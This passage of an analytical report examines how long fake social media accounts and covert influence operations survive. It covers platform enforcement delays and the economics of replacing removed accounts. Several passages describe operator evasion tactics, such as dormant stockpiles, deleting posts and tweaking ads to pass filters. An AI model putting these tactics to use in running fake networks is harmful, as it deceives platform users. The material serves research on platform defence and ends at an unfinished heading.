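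Disagreement over whether a rule or law was broken explains some refusals well. TikTok told Democracy Reporting International that about a fifth of the reported accounts had broken no rule, and a few of those decisions may have been right. In another test, the fact-checking group Science Feedback reported 125 posts to X that it considered clear breaches of EU sanctions. X removed one and replied that the rest broke no EU law. Disagreement is a poor explanation for the 90 accounts, because X eventually suspended nearly all of them.

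X also does not seem to have been patiently watching the network. Three months of monitoring should have turned up more than half of the extra accounts that a few academics said they found relatively easily.

Low priority is a more plausible explanation for the Chinese accounts, which had about 67 followers each. A moderator with limited time might reasonably leave them until last. But low priority doesn't explain the Turkish account, which had a million followers. By early 2024, other participants told the Post, X had for months sent nobody to the fortnightly meetings where companies shared information about such networks. On the available evidence, neglect best explains what X did in 2023 and early 2024, although outsiders can't tell whether X refused to look or had no staff left to do it.

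The platform's own case records could settle much of this if they showed, for each named account, when the tip arrived, when a reviewer first opened it, what the reviewer decided and why, and whether the platform limited the account's reach in the meantime. An early review that found no violation would point to disagreement with the tip. If a reviewer opened the case early and the platform later removed a much larger network, the platform was probably watching the accounts before it acted. If nobody opened the case until a journalist called, that would show neglect.

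Platforms do not publish data this detailed. X released no enforcement figures during the 2025 purchase experiment, according to NATO StratCom COE, the centre that ran it. Twitter used to give researchers the posts of networks it had removed, and it released six such datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. But researchers could not tell from these datasets how long Twitter had taken to act on a tip.

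Researchers could learn part of the answer without the platform's records. They could privately report several hundred fake accounts, include their full evidence for a random half, and publish nothing for a month. If lack of evidence causes the delay, the platform should remove the documented half first. If both halves stay up until a newspaper publishes the list, better evidence would not have helped.

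## How long accounts last, and how long the operations behind them last

Most inauthentic accounts never appear on a published list, so lag after notice can be measured for only a small share of them. Researchers have also measured whole account lifetimes, with results from less than a day to more than two years. Much of that range comes from how they chose the accounts. Accounts that a platform has already suspended tend to be shorter-lived than accounts that are still online, even on the same platform in the same week.

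### Spam accounts and hired bots

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) reports the shortest lifetimes. It examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Twitter caught 77% of them within a day of their first tweet. Fewer than 9% formed any ties with ordinary users, and about half tried to reach an audience by mentioning strangers in their tweets. Yet five spam campaigns in the same data, with 145,000 accounts in total, continued for months despite losing accounts every day.

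This sample contains only accounts that Twitter caught, so a spam account that it never noticed could not lower the 77%.

Gupta, Kuchhal and colleagues (2018) did include accounts that survived in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*. They followed a scam in which fake technicians advertised 41 toll-free numbers on Twitter, Facebook, Google+, YouTube and Flickr between April and October 2016. Six months later, 1,305 of the accounts, or 68.7%, were still online. The platforms had suspended roughly 600 others. About 35% of those had lasted no more than a day, but the average was 33 days, so the rest must have lasted about 50 days on average. The platforms removed only about one in nine of all the accounts within a day.

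The 33-day figure is probably too low. Gupta and colleagues did not know when each account was suspended, so they assumed it happened right after the account's last post in their data. An account that stopped posting in June and was suspended in December would count as a June suspension. The data also covered only about six months, so no recorded lifespan could be longer than that. The longest for a suspended account was 158 days.

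Gupta and colleagues contrast their 68.7% with the earlier Twitter study, in which 92% of accounts were suspended within three days, and conclude that platforms handle phone scams much worse than spam with web links. That comparison is unfair to the platforms, because the earlier sample included only suspended accounts. Among suspended accounts alone, 35% were suspended within a day in Gupta's study and 77% in the earlier one, which is still a large difference.

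An account can also stop working years before the platform suspends it, if it ever does. In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2022) studied accounts that had delivered retweets another researcher bought from online sellers. In October 2020, about three and a half years after the purchase, 862 of these accounts were still on Twitter. Nearly all of them had been busy only between March and August 2017. The number active fell from 379 on 25 August to 17 the next day. Twitter had probably locked the accounts that stopped, for example by demanding a phone number, and then left them on the site.

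Twitter did suspend another 5,332 accounts that had promoted the same customers. Seventy percent of these were registered within four days in October 2013, but most did not start retweeting until 2015. Elmas and colleagues estimate that the bots in their data stayed active for six months to two and a half years.

The suspended accounts look manufactured, while many of the survivors seem to have been real people's accounts that were hijacked. 33 of the owners complained on Twitter about being hacked. Studying only the survivors would therefore have suggested a different kind of bot than studying only the suspended accounts. The sample can't be used to calculate a suspension rate, because the team discarded another 780 accounts that Twitter had not suspended and that might have been genuine. The accounts also all came from a few sellers.

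*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) tracked a much larger group, 212,916 bots that pushed slogans onto Turkey's list of trending topics. The bots all posted the slogan with random Turkish words in about the same minute, then deleted the posts. Twitter purged the bots in bulk several times, but their operators soon replaced them. In October and November 2021, for example, more than 10,000 bots stopped operating. Fake slogans had made up about 30% of Turkey's top five trends that year. Their share fell to 10% by March 2022 but was back at 20% by November.

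In February 2023, 59% of the accounts in the main sample still existed. Of those, 65% first attacked more than a year after they were created, and only 14% within three months. Elmas suspects that operators or their suppliers keep old accounts in reserve for use after a purge. The timing of first attacks supports this: 84% of the surviving accounts created in 2020 first attacked in 2021 or later, with peaks around the purges.

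The 65% figure calls for some caution. Elmas had creation dates only for accounts that still existed, so it isn't clear whether old accounts were common among the bots or merely better at surviving. The main sample held 1% of all tweets, so an account's first recorded attack may have come well after its real first one. Some of the bots were also hijacked accounts, and the year before their first attack may have been normal use by their owners. The researchers deliberately gave one account's password to a phishing site, and that account took part in 563 attacks over six months.

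More surprisingly, about 40% of the bots had disappeared by 2023 whether Elmas had seen them attack once or more than 20 times. If the attacks had given the bots away, the busiest should have disappeared most often. Twitter seems instead to have removed whole groups at certain times, with little regard to what each account had done.

### A 97% suspension rate without dates

The largest sample comes from *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), which searched an archive of posts that X's software had labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. The search found about a million accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. The paper classed 734,173 of these as coordinated because at least half of what each account posted consisted of stock phrases that several accounts repeated. The most common phrase, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared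 more than 65 million times.

By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22% of 57,200 accounts drawn at random from the other Chinese-language accounts. The archive had kept the posts of accounts that X later suspended, so the study avoids the main weakness of searching the live site, where those posts are missing.

Ichikawa and colleagues describe a single, undated status check, which cannot show how quickly X acted. The check presumably came after the archive closed on 31 March 2026 and must have come before the paper appeared in October. X could have suspended an account within an hour of its posting in May 2024, or two years later.

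Half of the coordinated accounts were less than 237 days old when the archive closed, so they were created after early August 2025. X had suspended more than nine in ten of those by October 2026 at the latest, so the suspended accounts lasted at most about 14 months and may have lasted far less.

The median coordinated account went only 1.8 days from its first post to its last. That may be how long X took to catch it. The suspended accounts had shorter active lives than the survivors, as one would expect if suspension ended them. But the data would look much the same if operators used accounts for two days and then abandoned them, even if X didn't suspend them until a year later.

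On 9 April 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said it was suspending 208 accounts a minute, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which cites WIRED. At that rate, X could have suspended all 710,595 accounts in less than two and a half days. If the status check came after April, that purge may account for much of the 97%. Weekly checks from 2024 onward would have shown whether it did.

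The suspension rate also applies to spam that is unusually easy to catch, because operators registered many of these accounts seconds apart and had them repeat the same few phrases. Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network that varied its wording, for instance with an AI model, would not have met the definition of coordination. Some such accounts may be in the comparison sample. Even in this easily caught group, 22,394 accounts were still active, more than the 18,739 that the first purchase experiment traced across all its platforms.

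### How fast enforcement leaves old accounts behind

A platform can remove nearly every fake account within a day and still have mostly old ones. Suppose operators create 100 accounts every day. The platform removes 99 of them after one day and misses one, which lasts 1,000 days. Once this has gone on for 1,000 days, the accounts alive on any given day are:

99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099

About 91% of them (1,000 of 1,099) are long-lived, although only 1% of new accounts are. This is a case of *Little's law*, a result from the study of queues:

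accounts alive = accounts created per day × average lifetime

The average lifetime here is 10.99 days, and 100 × 10.99 is again 1,099. The single survivor in each day's batch adds about ten days to that average, and the other 99 accounts together add about one.

Removing new accounts faster would barely help this platform. Catching the 99 in half a day instead of a whole day would cut the number of live fake accounts by less than 5%, while finding the long-lived accounts after 500 days instead of 1,000 would cut it by about 45%.

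The example also shows how the choice of sample can decide the result. Three researchers could study this platform without making a mistake and report the following.

| Accounts sampled | Share that last only one day | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts created on one day | 99% | 1 day |
| All accounts suspended in one month | 99% | 1 day |
| All accounts alive on one day | 9% | About 450 days |

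The 2011 Twitter study belongs in the second row. The purchase experiments are closer to the third row, because sellers fill orders with accounts that have survived long enough to be in stock. The accounts that sellers use can therefore have a half-life of two months, even on a platform that suspends most spam accounts within a day of their first tweet.

On real platforms, operators create accounts at an uneven rate, and accounts have more than two possible lifetimes. But the basic effect requires only that a small share of accounts last far longer than the rest, and the studies above suggest that such accounts exist.

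The timing of a search also affects how much spam it finds, because moderators have had the least time to remove the newest spam. After a fatal fire in Urumqi on 24 November 2022 set off protests across China, people who searched Twitter for the names of Chinese cities found large amounts of pornographic spam, which some analysts took for a government effort to bury the news. A search for 39 city names on 29 November showed a spike that had peaked at about 70,000 tweets the day before. *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* (2022), from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that the same search on 8 December found a peak almost 50% lower, apparently because much of the spam had disappeared. A search a few days earlier in the month would also have shown a "surge" for the same reason.

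Most of the accounts in that search were about a month old or less. This is consistent with a platform full of old accounts, because the search collected tweets. Such a sample gives heavy weight to new spam accounts that post hundreds of times before they are suspended, and it misses dormant accounts that have not yet been used.

Investigators usually notice a network because it posts something, so samples of exposed networks leave out quiet accounts and those that a platform's filters blocked before anybody saw them. These samples can show how long the exposed accounts stayed up after somebody named them, but not how long fake accounts usually last.

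### Accounts in storage

Companies have recently reported very large numbers of accounts without giving the dates that would turn them into lifetimes.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) announced the removal of more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, most of them dormant. A script had apparently created them in bursts, and many had unpronounceable Hindi names. Meta thinks the makers were storing the accounts until they looked old enough to pass as genuine, and probably meant to sell them to scammers. Meta removed them under its fraud rules, so they do not count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

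Dormant accounts are hard to find because most detection systems look for suspicious behaviour. Meta says it had to rely on other signs, including names and details from registration. It does not give the accounts' ages, and if most of them never posted, their lifetimes could not be measured from first activity.

The claims about X are larger but less detailed. In February 2026, Bier wrote that China had "a pool of 5-10 million accounts" registered before X tightened its sign-up process, and that it used them to flood searches with pornography during political unrest, according to Domino Theory's *X Says China Floods Site With Porn to Drown Out Unrest*. Even 5 million would be nearly seven times the number of coordinated accounts in the Japanese-language study. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* describes Bier's claim as an allegation "of enormous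 consequence" that he made in passing, in reply to complaints about search.

A pool of that size is plausible, given how many accounts spammers register. The claim that the Chinese government controls it is more doubtful. Ichikawa and colleagues estimate that only 0.038% of the posts by their coordinated accounts made political claims, while more than a fifth offered ways to make money. When spam surged in November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the city of Zhuhai, they found that only three of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 posts with text mentioned the attack. Words about X's payments to creators, which had changed that week, were far more common. The Stanford analysis likewise concluded that the Urumqi spam was probably commercial and had been common before the protests.

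This evidence doesn't refute Bier. The Japanese-language study covers only one part of X and tested only one political event, and X can see login data that outside researchers can't. But commercial spammers could own most of such a pool, and users would see the same search page full of pornography either way.

X's announcement of the 200,000-account bot farm on 27 August 2026 has the same gaps. X did not say when the operators had created the accounts or when the accounts had started posting, so the announcement is evidence that X found a large network, but it doesn't show whether X found it quickly. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that only about 200 of the accounts, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. DiResta points out that some politicians nevertheless described all 200,000 as campaigning against data centres.

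Such announcements would be useful if they gave the dates of each account's creation, first post and suspension. X has all three dates for the accounts it suspends, and Meta has them for the 575,000. Both companies could publish the distribution of these dates without revealing how they detected the accounts.

### Operations that return

Researchers can reconstruct an operation's history only by tracing the same people or methods across many takedowns. The operations they know by name are not typical. An operation that runs for six years gives investigators many more chances to notice it than one that runs for six weeks, and the best-hidden ones may still be unknown.

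*Secondary Infektion*, the six-year Russian campaign that used most of its accounts only once, posted its stories on about 300 platforms, including small blogs and forums. The operation was hard to disrupt because a platform that found one account learned little about the next, and no company could see more than a fraction of the activity. But an account with a single post has no followers and no reputation, so the operators had to hope somebody else would spread each story.

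Spamouflage took the opposite approach and used accounts in bulk. The operation has been running since about 2018, according to Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta 'Spamouflage' Accounts*, and the research firm Graphika described it publicly in September 2019. Twitter was also removing Chinese state-backed networks. According to Domino Theory, it removed 936 accounts in 2019, then a core of 23,750 in 2020 along with about 150,000 that amplified them. When Meta deleted over 7,000 Facebook accounts and almost 1,000 pages belonging to Spamouflage in 2023, the operation was about five years old and had been publicly known for nearly four. Nobody knows how large it would have grown without the takedowns, so its survival doesn't show that they failed.

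*Doppelganger* has the best-documented recent history, because Meta has followed it closely since 2022. That year Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, one of them the Social Design Agency, an IT and public relations firm. In August 2026 Meta reported that the operation had stopped and then come back, which is unusual.

| Date | What Meta observed |
|---|---|
| 2022 | First public report on Doppelganger |
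| 2023–2024 | Ads lead to fake news sites through chains of redirects, which show the real page only to visitors from the target country |
| Late 2024 | A switch to very large numbers of crude picture ads without links, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel |
| Late January 2026 | Daily activity suddenly stops |
| March 2026 | The same kind of ads return, now aimed at Hungary before its election |
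| Late May 2026 | Ads aimed at France and Germany resume, but not those aimed at Israel |

The pause lasted just over a month, and Meta does not explain it. A researcher who had stopped watching in February would probably have concluded that the operation lasted a little under four years and that whatever Meta had done that winter ended it. Operation lifetimes have the same censoring problem as account lifetimes, because the last known activity is often just the last before somebody stopped looking.

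While the main campaign continued, the people behind it set up smaller ones. Meta removed a network of 10 Facebook accounts, 7 pages and 4 Instagram accounts that it linked to the Social Design Agency. It attributed two other networks to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019 and US prosecutors have tied to Doppelganger. One promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. The other ran slanted opinion polls in Moldova and the United States, then advertised the results as if they were research.

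The polling campaign would probably count as a new operation under the rule Nimmo and Hutchins proposed, since a fake polling institute has little in common with crude picture ads. Meta instead traces the people and contractors, and it removed several of the Social Design Agency's networks under its rules against repeat offenders. Meta's approach is better for predicting whether someone will try again, but Nimmo and Hutchins's rule is better for judging whether existing defences will detect the attempt.

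Meta writes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It also argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of the operators' work, and Doppelganger's ads seem to support this. In 2022 the operation copied the websites of real newspapers, but by late 2024 it was putting a line of text on a picture. The newer campaigns, with tailored personas and polls, are more elaborate again, so the decline may not last.

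### Persistence without an audience

An operation that survives for years may have hardly any readers. Meta says its automated systems usually block ads from Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks, before anyone sees them. Outsiders can't verify that, but the three offshoot networks described above had at most about 30,000 followers between them. In the same report, Meta described an Iranian network of only 35 accounts that used invented activists and had about 79,400 followers on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

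Even follower counts can overstate an operation's reach, since followers may be fake too. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* says in its headline that the accounts posted "to thousands of followers". Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the network and found essentially no audience, DiResta reports. The six networks that Twitter disclosed in October 2022, three Chinese and three Iranian, also got little engagement. Of their 705,864 tweets about the US midterm elections or related topics, 84% got no likes.

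The Chinese-language accounts on Japanese X mostly talked to one another. More than half of their mentions went to other coordinated accounts, and most reactions to their widely shared posts came from inside the group. Posts with sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary were an exception, as around 40% of the reactions to them came from outside the Chinese-speaking population. X had suspended 91.2% of the accounts that mainly posted what the researchers classed as illegal material, and all of those that mainly posted political claims. The difference is modest, but it is in the wrong direction if the aim is to protect ordinary users from what they are most likely to see.

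The Turkish bots instead reached a large public through Twitter's trending list. Many had empty profiles, and they deleted their tweets almost immediately, so hardly anyone could have read them. But the list still counted the deleted tweets. In February 2023, about 200 bots tweeted a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, all within the same minute. The slogan reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide. By then the bots had deleted the tweets, and suspending the accounts that afternoon would have been too late to keep the slogan off the list.

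## Why enforcement is slow and networks return

Platforms avoid suspending every account that looks suspicious, even though that would remove fake accounts fastest, because they would also suspend a great many real people. The rarer the fakes are, the larger the share of suspended accounts that belong to real people.

### The risk of suspending real people

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. How far a platform can trust its flags depends on what share of all accounts are fake. In its report on the second half of 2025 under the EU's disinformation code, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. That estimate covers every kind of fake account. The accounts of a single covert operation are far rarer, so the last column below uses an assumed share of 0.1%.

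| Out of 100,000 accounts | If 5% are fake | If 0.1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Real accounts flagged | 950 of 95,000 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. But when only 0.1% of accounts are fake, the real accounts it flags by mistake outnumber the fakes it catches by eleven to one. For 95% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 21,000 real accounts.

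A second check makes the flags much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81 fakes and about 10 real accounts fail both checks, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. But the platform then misses 19 of the 100 fakes instead of 10, and takes longer to decide, especially if a person does the second check. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an unusual but honest account may fail both checks for the same reason.

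Even a rule that sounds clear-cut can catch the wrong account. Twitter used to limit each account to 2,400 tweets a day. Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, found 1,715 accounts that seemed to exceed the limit during one month in 2021. Automatically suspending them would have shut down Amazon's help desk, @AmazonHelp, which may have had special permission to exceed the limit.

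### What replacement costs the operator

A platform can remove the right accounts and still achieve little if the operator can replace them for almost nothing. At a steady removal rate, the bill is:

daily cost = accounts held × daily removal rate × price of one account

In the 2025 purchase experiment, accounts on X had a half-life of about 14 days, so an operator loses about 4.9% of them each day. At €0.013 per replacement, keeping 1,000 accounts running costs 64 cents a day (1,000 × 0.049 × €0.013). The table shows the same calculation for all seven platforms, using the prices and removal rates that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured.

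| Platform | Accounts to replace each day, out of 1,000 | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 92 | €66 |
| Bluesky | 23 | €2.65 |
| YouTube | 23 | €1.53 |
| Facebook | 14 | €1.21 |
| X | 49 | €0.64 |
| TikTok | 1 | €0.08 |
| Instagram | 7 | €0.06 |

An operator pays about 100 times as much to replace removed accounts on VKontakte as on X. VKontakte removes accounts about twice as fast, but its accounts cost 55 times as much, so most of the gap comes from the price. If X doubled its removal rate, the operator would pay another 64 cents a day. X would hurt the operator more by making accounts expensive to create.

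The price for X may be too low. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average cost of phone verification alone at $0.10 for an X account, which would bring the bill to about $5 a day. Failed verifications raise the cost further. In the paper's tests on Facebook, 21% of attempts to verify fake American accounts worked with one big provider and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, each successful verification costs nearly five times the list price.

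Governments can raise these prices. Across all platforms, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.10 in the UK. The researchers attribute the higher prices to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Forty-nine Japanese numbers a day would cost about $240, but an operator who wants to post on X about Japanese politics can use a British or Russian number. One country's rules work better on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number and a foreign one looks suspicious. Verifications for those two apps cost about a dollar, and prices rose 12% to 15% in the month before national elections.

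The formula covers only the account itself, not the work of giving a new account a believable history and winning back its followers. An operator who depends on one trusted persona therefore loses far more than 1.3 cents when X suspends it. On the other hand, the formula assumes every account faces the same risk of suspension. An operator who keeps buying replacements gradually collects accounts the platform has overlooked, and then needs fewer new ones.

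AI has made it easier to give fake accounts a believable history. Every covert network described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form. One Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and gave its imaginary analysts matching photographs, videos and research papers. But only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

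Removing accounts also leaves their suppliers in business. In 2022 Bay and colleagues concluded that the platforms' actions had not materially changed the manipulation industry. Latvia's financial intelligence unit was able to trace four of the ten cryptocurrency payments in the 2025 experiment. One Russian seller had received about $265,000 in 26 months through a single deposit address.

### Urgent cases and deliberate waiting

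Facebook took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta, or about 12 million a day. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software has to handle nearly all of them, and the company has to ration its investigators' time. Meta says it prioritizes fake accounts "that seek to cause harm".

Platforms can decide almost immediately when a case has priority. On 4 November 2018, two days before the US midterm elections, the FBI told Facebook about accounts that it believed foreign entities were running. Facebook's *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (2018) reports that the company quickly identified a set of accounts and blocked them immediately. That July, Facebook had removed another network of 32 Pages and accounts about two weeks after finding the first of them (Facebook, 2018), and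 it later said it had hurried because of an approaching event. Small networks that involve no election or physical danger have to wait behind cases like these.

Platforms sometimes delay a removal on purpose. Facebook (2018) said it prefers to watch a sophisticated network until further analysis turns up little new, because an early removal warns the operator. It removes amateurs sooner because it expects to find them again. An approaching election can speed up a removal, but it can also delay one if the company thinks acting early would give the operator time to regroup before the vote.

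A small example shows when waiting pays. Investigators know of 100 accounts and believe that another 200 belong to the same network. If the platform acts now, the hidden 200 will last 90 more days. If it waits w days and then removes everything, the 100 known accounts stay up w days longer, but the other 200 go after w days instead of 90. Waiting therefore reduces the total time that fake accounts spend online if:

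100 × w < 200 × (90 − w)

This holds for any wait under 60 days. Waiting a year would be worthwhile only if the hidden accounts would otherwise have survived at least 18 months. This calculation excludes the benefit Facebook emphasises, which is that investigators may learn things that help them recognise the operator next time.

Facebook once took a year to remove a set of Pages and accounts that were part of a larger Iranian operation. According to *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018), the company first discovered them in August 2017 and removed them in August 2018, by which time about 813,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Facebook cited a "tension" between acting quickly and understanding the network. But it also said that it expanded this part of the investigation only in July 2018, as it prepared for the midterms, so the case may simply have waited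 eleven months for investigators' attention.

Platforms can remove a network before they know who is behind it. Facebook removed the 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018 without naming a culprit, and its security chief explained that it could enforce its rules without being confident about who was responsible.

Coordinating with other organisations can add to the delay, but it may achieve more, because scammers who have been arrested can't immediately open new accounts. In May 2026 Meta, the US Justice Department, Thai police and several companies moved against scam centres in Southeast Asia at the same time. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and the police arrested 63 people. Meta says it removed some of the accounts before the operation began, so it evidently did not delay every removal until then.

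### Old accounts and deleted posts

Operators also slow detection by giving the platform little to look at. The dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan had done almost nothing. The operators of a Russian network aimed at Hungary created some Pages months before the 2026 election, posted ordinary news on them, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign started. Filters for bad behaviour would have found none until then. The simultaneous renaming was conspicuous, though, and Meta removed the network before the vote. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept reserve accounts so that its invented news outlets could survive a takedown.

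Other operators post and then delete the evidence. An account that had reached Twitter's daily limit could delete its tweets and start again. Torres-Lugo and colleagues found accounts that appeared to post more than 26,000 tweets in a day this way. They also found groups of accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked the same tweet before its author deleted it, probably to manipulate the ranking system.

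The team could see this only because it had access to a paid feed of deletion notices, which recorded nearly 1.2 billion deletions in 30 days. A researcher without the feed has to compare an account's tweet count from one day to the next, and that method misses about 45% of deletions on average.

By September 2021, around four months later, Twitter had suspended only 13 of the 1,715 accounts over the limit, or 0.8%, compared with 7.3% of accounts that had deleted many tweets on just one day. Some of the 1,715 may have been innocent, since only 120 broke the limit more than once and Twitter's counts were sometimes out of date. Still, although deletion hid these accounts from outsiders, Twitter could detect them because it produced the records that revealed them.

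### Platforms with different rules

An operation removed from one platform can continue on another with looser rules. The law does not usually require platforms to remove covert political networks (Goldstein, 2024, *Old Meets New in Online Influence*), so each company decides how hard to look. Operators therefore have a reason to move to the least strict platform, or at least to take fewer precautions there. They also make small changes to get past enforcement. After Meta blocked one of Doppelganger's ads, the operators kept resubmitting it with a thicker line through the text. They also paired political captions with pictures of croissants to test which combinations would get through.

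Riddell, Graf and Foster, in *Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?*, followed three operations after governments or platforms had exposed them.

- **NAEBC**, a fake right-wing news site linked to the Internet Research Agency, lost its accounts on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn but kept them on Gab and Parler. Gab's chief executive said of the operation, "It's irrelevant to us who runs it or why." The site published more than 30 articles in the two weeks after its exposure.
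- **News Front**, a pro-Russian outlet in Crimea, had its Facebook accounts removed in May 2020. It then copied its articles to at least 17 other web addresses that did not carry its name, probably to get past blocks on links to the original site.
- **Enemies of the People**, a site that published the personal details of US election officials, was back about a month after the FBI attributed it to Iran. The new version claimed to be the work of "American patriots". Its accounts on social media no longer used the site's name.

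Gab never removed the operation's accounts because it had no rule to enforce. The other two operations returned by changing whatever the platforms were using to recognise them. Riddell and colleagues conclude that enforcement does not deter such groups, but they chose three that kept going. They mention that other groups give up immediately after exposure, so their cases can't show which response is more common.

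### Advertising money

Platforms earn advertising revenue from some of the accounts they suspect of fraud. Horwitz and Tham reported in a Reuters investigation, based on Meta's internal documents, that Meta charges higher rates to advertisers it thinks are likely scammers. It bans them only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to the Gulf Times version of the story.

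A 95% threshold is defensible because detectors easily flag honest people by mistake. The higher rates are harder to justify. Meta says they are meant to deter scammers, but it could instead hold back the ads until the advertiser proved its identity, so that it earned nothing from advertisers while it was unsure about them.

One document from late 2024 put Meta's annual revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. TechSpot reported that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion and judged that they would be "much smaller than the revenue from scam ads". According to figures described by Fortune (2025), about $3 billion of Meta's $18 billion in Chinese advertising revenue in 2024 came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned material.

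Meta replied that the documents give a selective and distorted view, and that its internal estimate of 10.1% of revenue from prohibited ads was too inclusive. Courts may have to decide. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, alleging that Meta profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in an earlier case that its terms never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users.

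Ad revenue doesn't explain why covert political networks survive. No such network in Meta's August 2026 report spent more than about $27,600 on ads, which is a negligible amount for a company of Meta's size. Most fake accounts buy no ads at all. With these accounts, platforms are probably tempted to save money on investigators.

### Fewer outsiders looking

Outside tips can greatly speed up detection. In July 2018 the security firm FireEye told Facebook about "Liberty Front Press", a network whose first known accounts dated from 2013. Facebook had missed the network or left it alone for at least five years, but after the tip it traced the network to Iranian state media and removed it by 21 August.

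Research by groups outside the platforms has since declined. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, often using data the platforms supplied. DiResta, who worked on many of them, argued in September 2026 that American politicians had portrayed this research as censorship and dismantled the system that exposed foreign networks. That August, X had announced that it had taken down a Chinese bot farm, its first public takedown in years. A State Department official praised the announcement as a "shift" towards exposure, but DiResta replied that Stanford and the old Twitter used to do the same thing.

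She is defending her own work, but the documents she cites support what she says about censorship. During the 2020 election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent her project 15 relevant tips, none of which included a request to remove anything. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the project sent them.

Meta used to show networks to Stanford, the research firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab before removing them, so that researchers could study the accounts while they were live. That practice also seemed to have slowed by the end of 2024, according to Goldstein.

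Nobody has measured how much this decline has delayed takedowns. Many of Stanford's analyses covered networks that a platform had already found, so they could not have sped up those removals, though they could help another platform recognise the same operation. Companies also still warn one another, although a tip only helps if the company that receives it acts on it. Meta found the Burke Institute network after a tip from OpenAI, and it exchanges information about scams with more than 95 partners. The bigger loss is probably the independent view across platforms, since each company sees mainly its own part of an operation.

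### Whether steady pressure works

Meta accepts that most of its opponents come back. Scam centres have turned up in new countries after raids in Southeast Asia, and spyware companies have returned under new names. Meta still defends steady pressure, which it says limits the reach of these operations and the quality of their work. It aims to make rebuilding harder faster than the operators can adapt.

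The best figure in its favour concerns scam ads with fake videos of famous people. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. But the scammers then began to pose as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities victims find harder to check. The 80% fall therefore measures success against one trick and may be a poor guide to how many people lost money.

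Enforcement pressure probably works best on operations that need an audience. The network aimed at Hungary had about 15,200 followers, which its operators cannot replace for a few cents each. Pressure has much less effect on operations like the Turkish trend bots, which need only enough accounts to post the same words in the same minute. The full cost of a takedown to such an operation is close to 64 cents a day.

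### Limits and choices

Base rates and dormant accounts are technical limits. Every large platform has far more real users than members of any one covert network, and no software can judge an account by its behaviour before the account has done anything. Most of the other causes involve decisions about money, rules or priorities.

The clearest evidence for this comes from platforms whose removal speed varies widely. TikTok removed most of the reported political impersonators within a day, but only 4% of the purchased accounts in five weeks. Impersonators are easier to judge, but X's speed varied just as much on a single list of accounts from Meta. X left almost all of those accounts up for more than two months, then removed most of them within two weeks.

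Differences between platforms support the same conclusion. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote a program to create accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. X and Instagram made the program solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. TikTok and YouTube did not require one. CAPTCHAs are a weak barrier because other companies sell solutions, but any platform could add them.

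VKontakte's 96% removal rate is of limited use as a standard for other platforms. VKontakte accepts new registrations only through its mobile app and requires government-backed identification from advertisers, and the researchers note that its results fit a wider effort to strengthen digital control. Users elsewhere might not accept such checks. The experiments also counted only the fake accounts each platform removed, not the real people who lost their accounts, so a platform could score 96% by suspending everyone it had doubts about. TikTok could surely remove more than 4% of fake accounts, but nobody outside the company knows how many real users it would suspend by mistake.

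## How long AI-run accounts have lasted on social platforms

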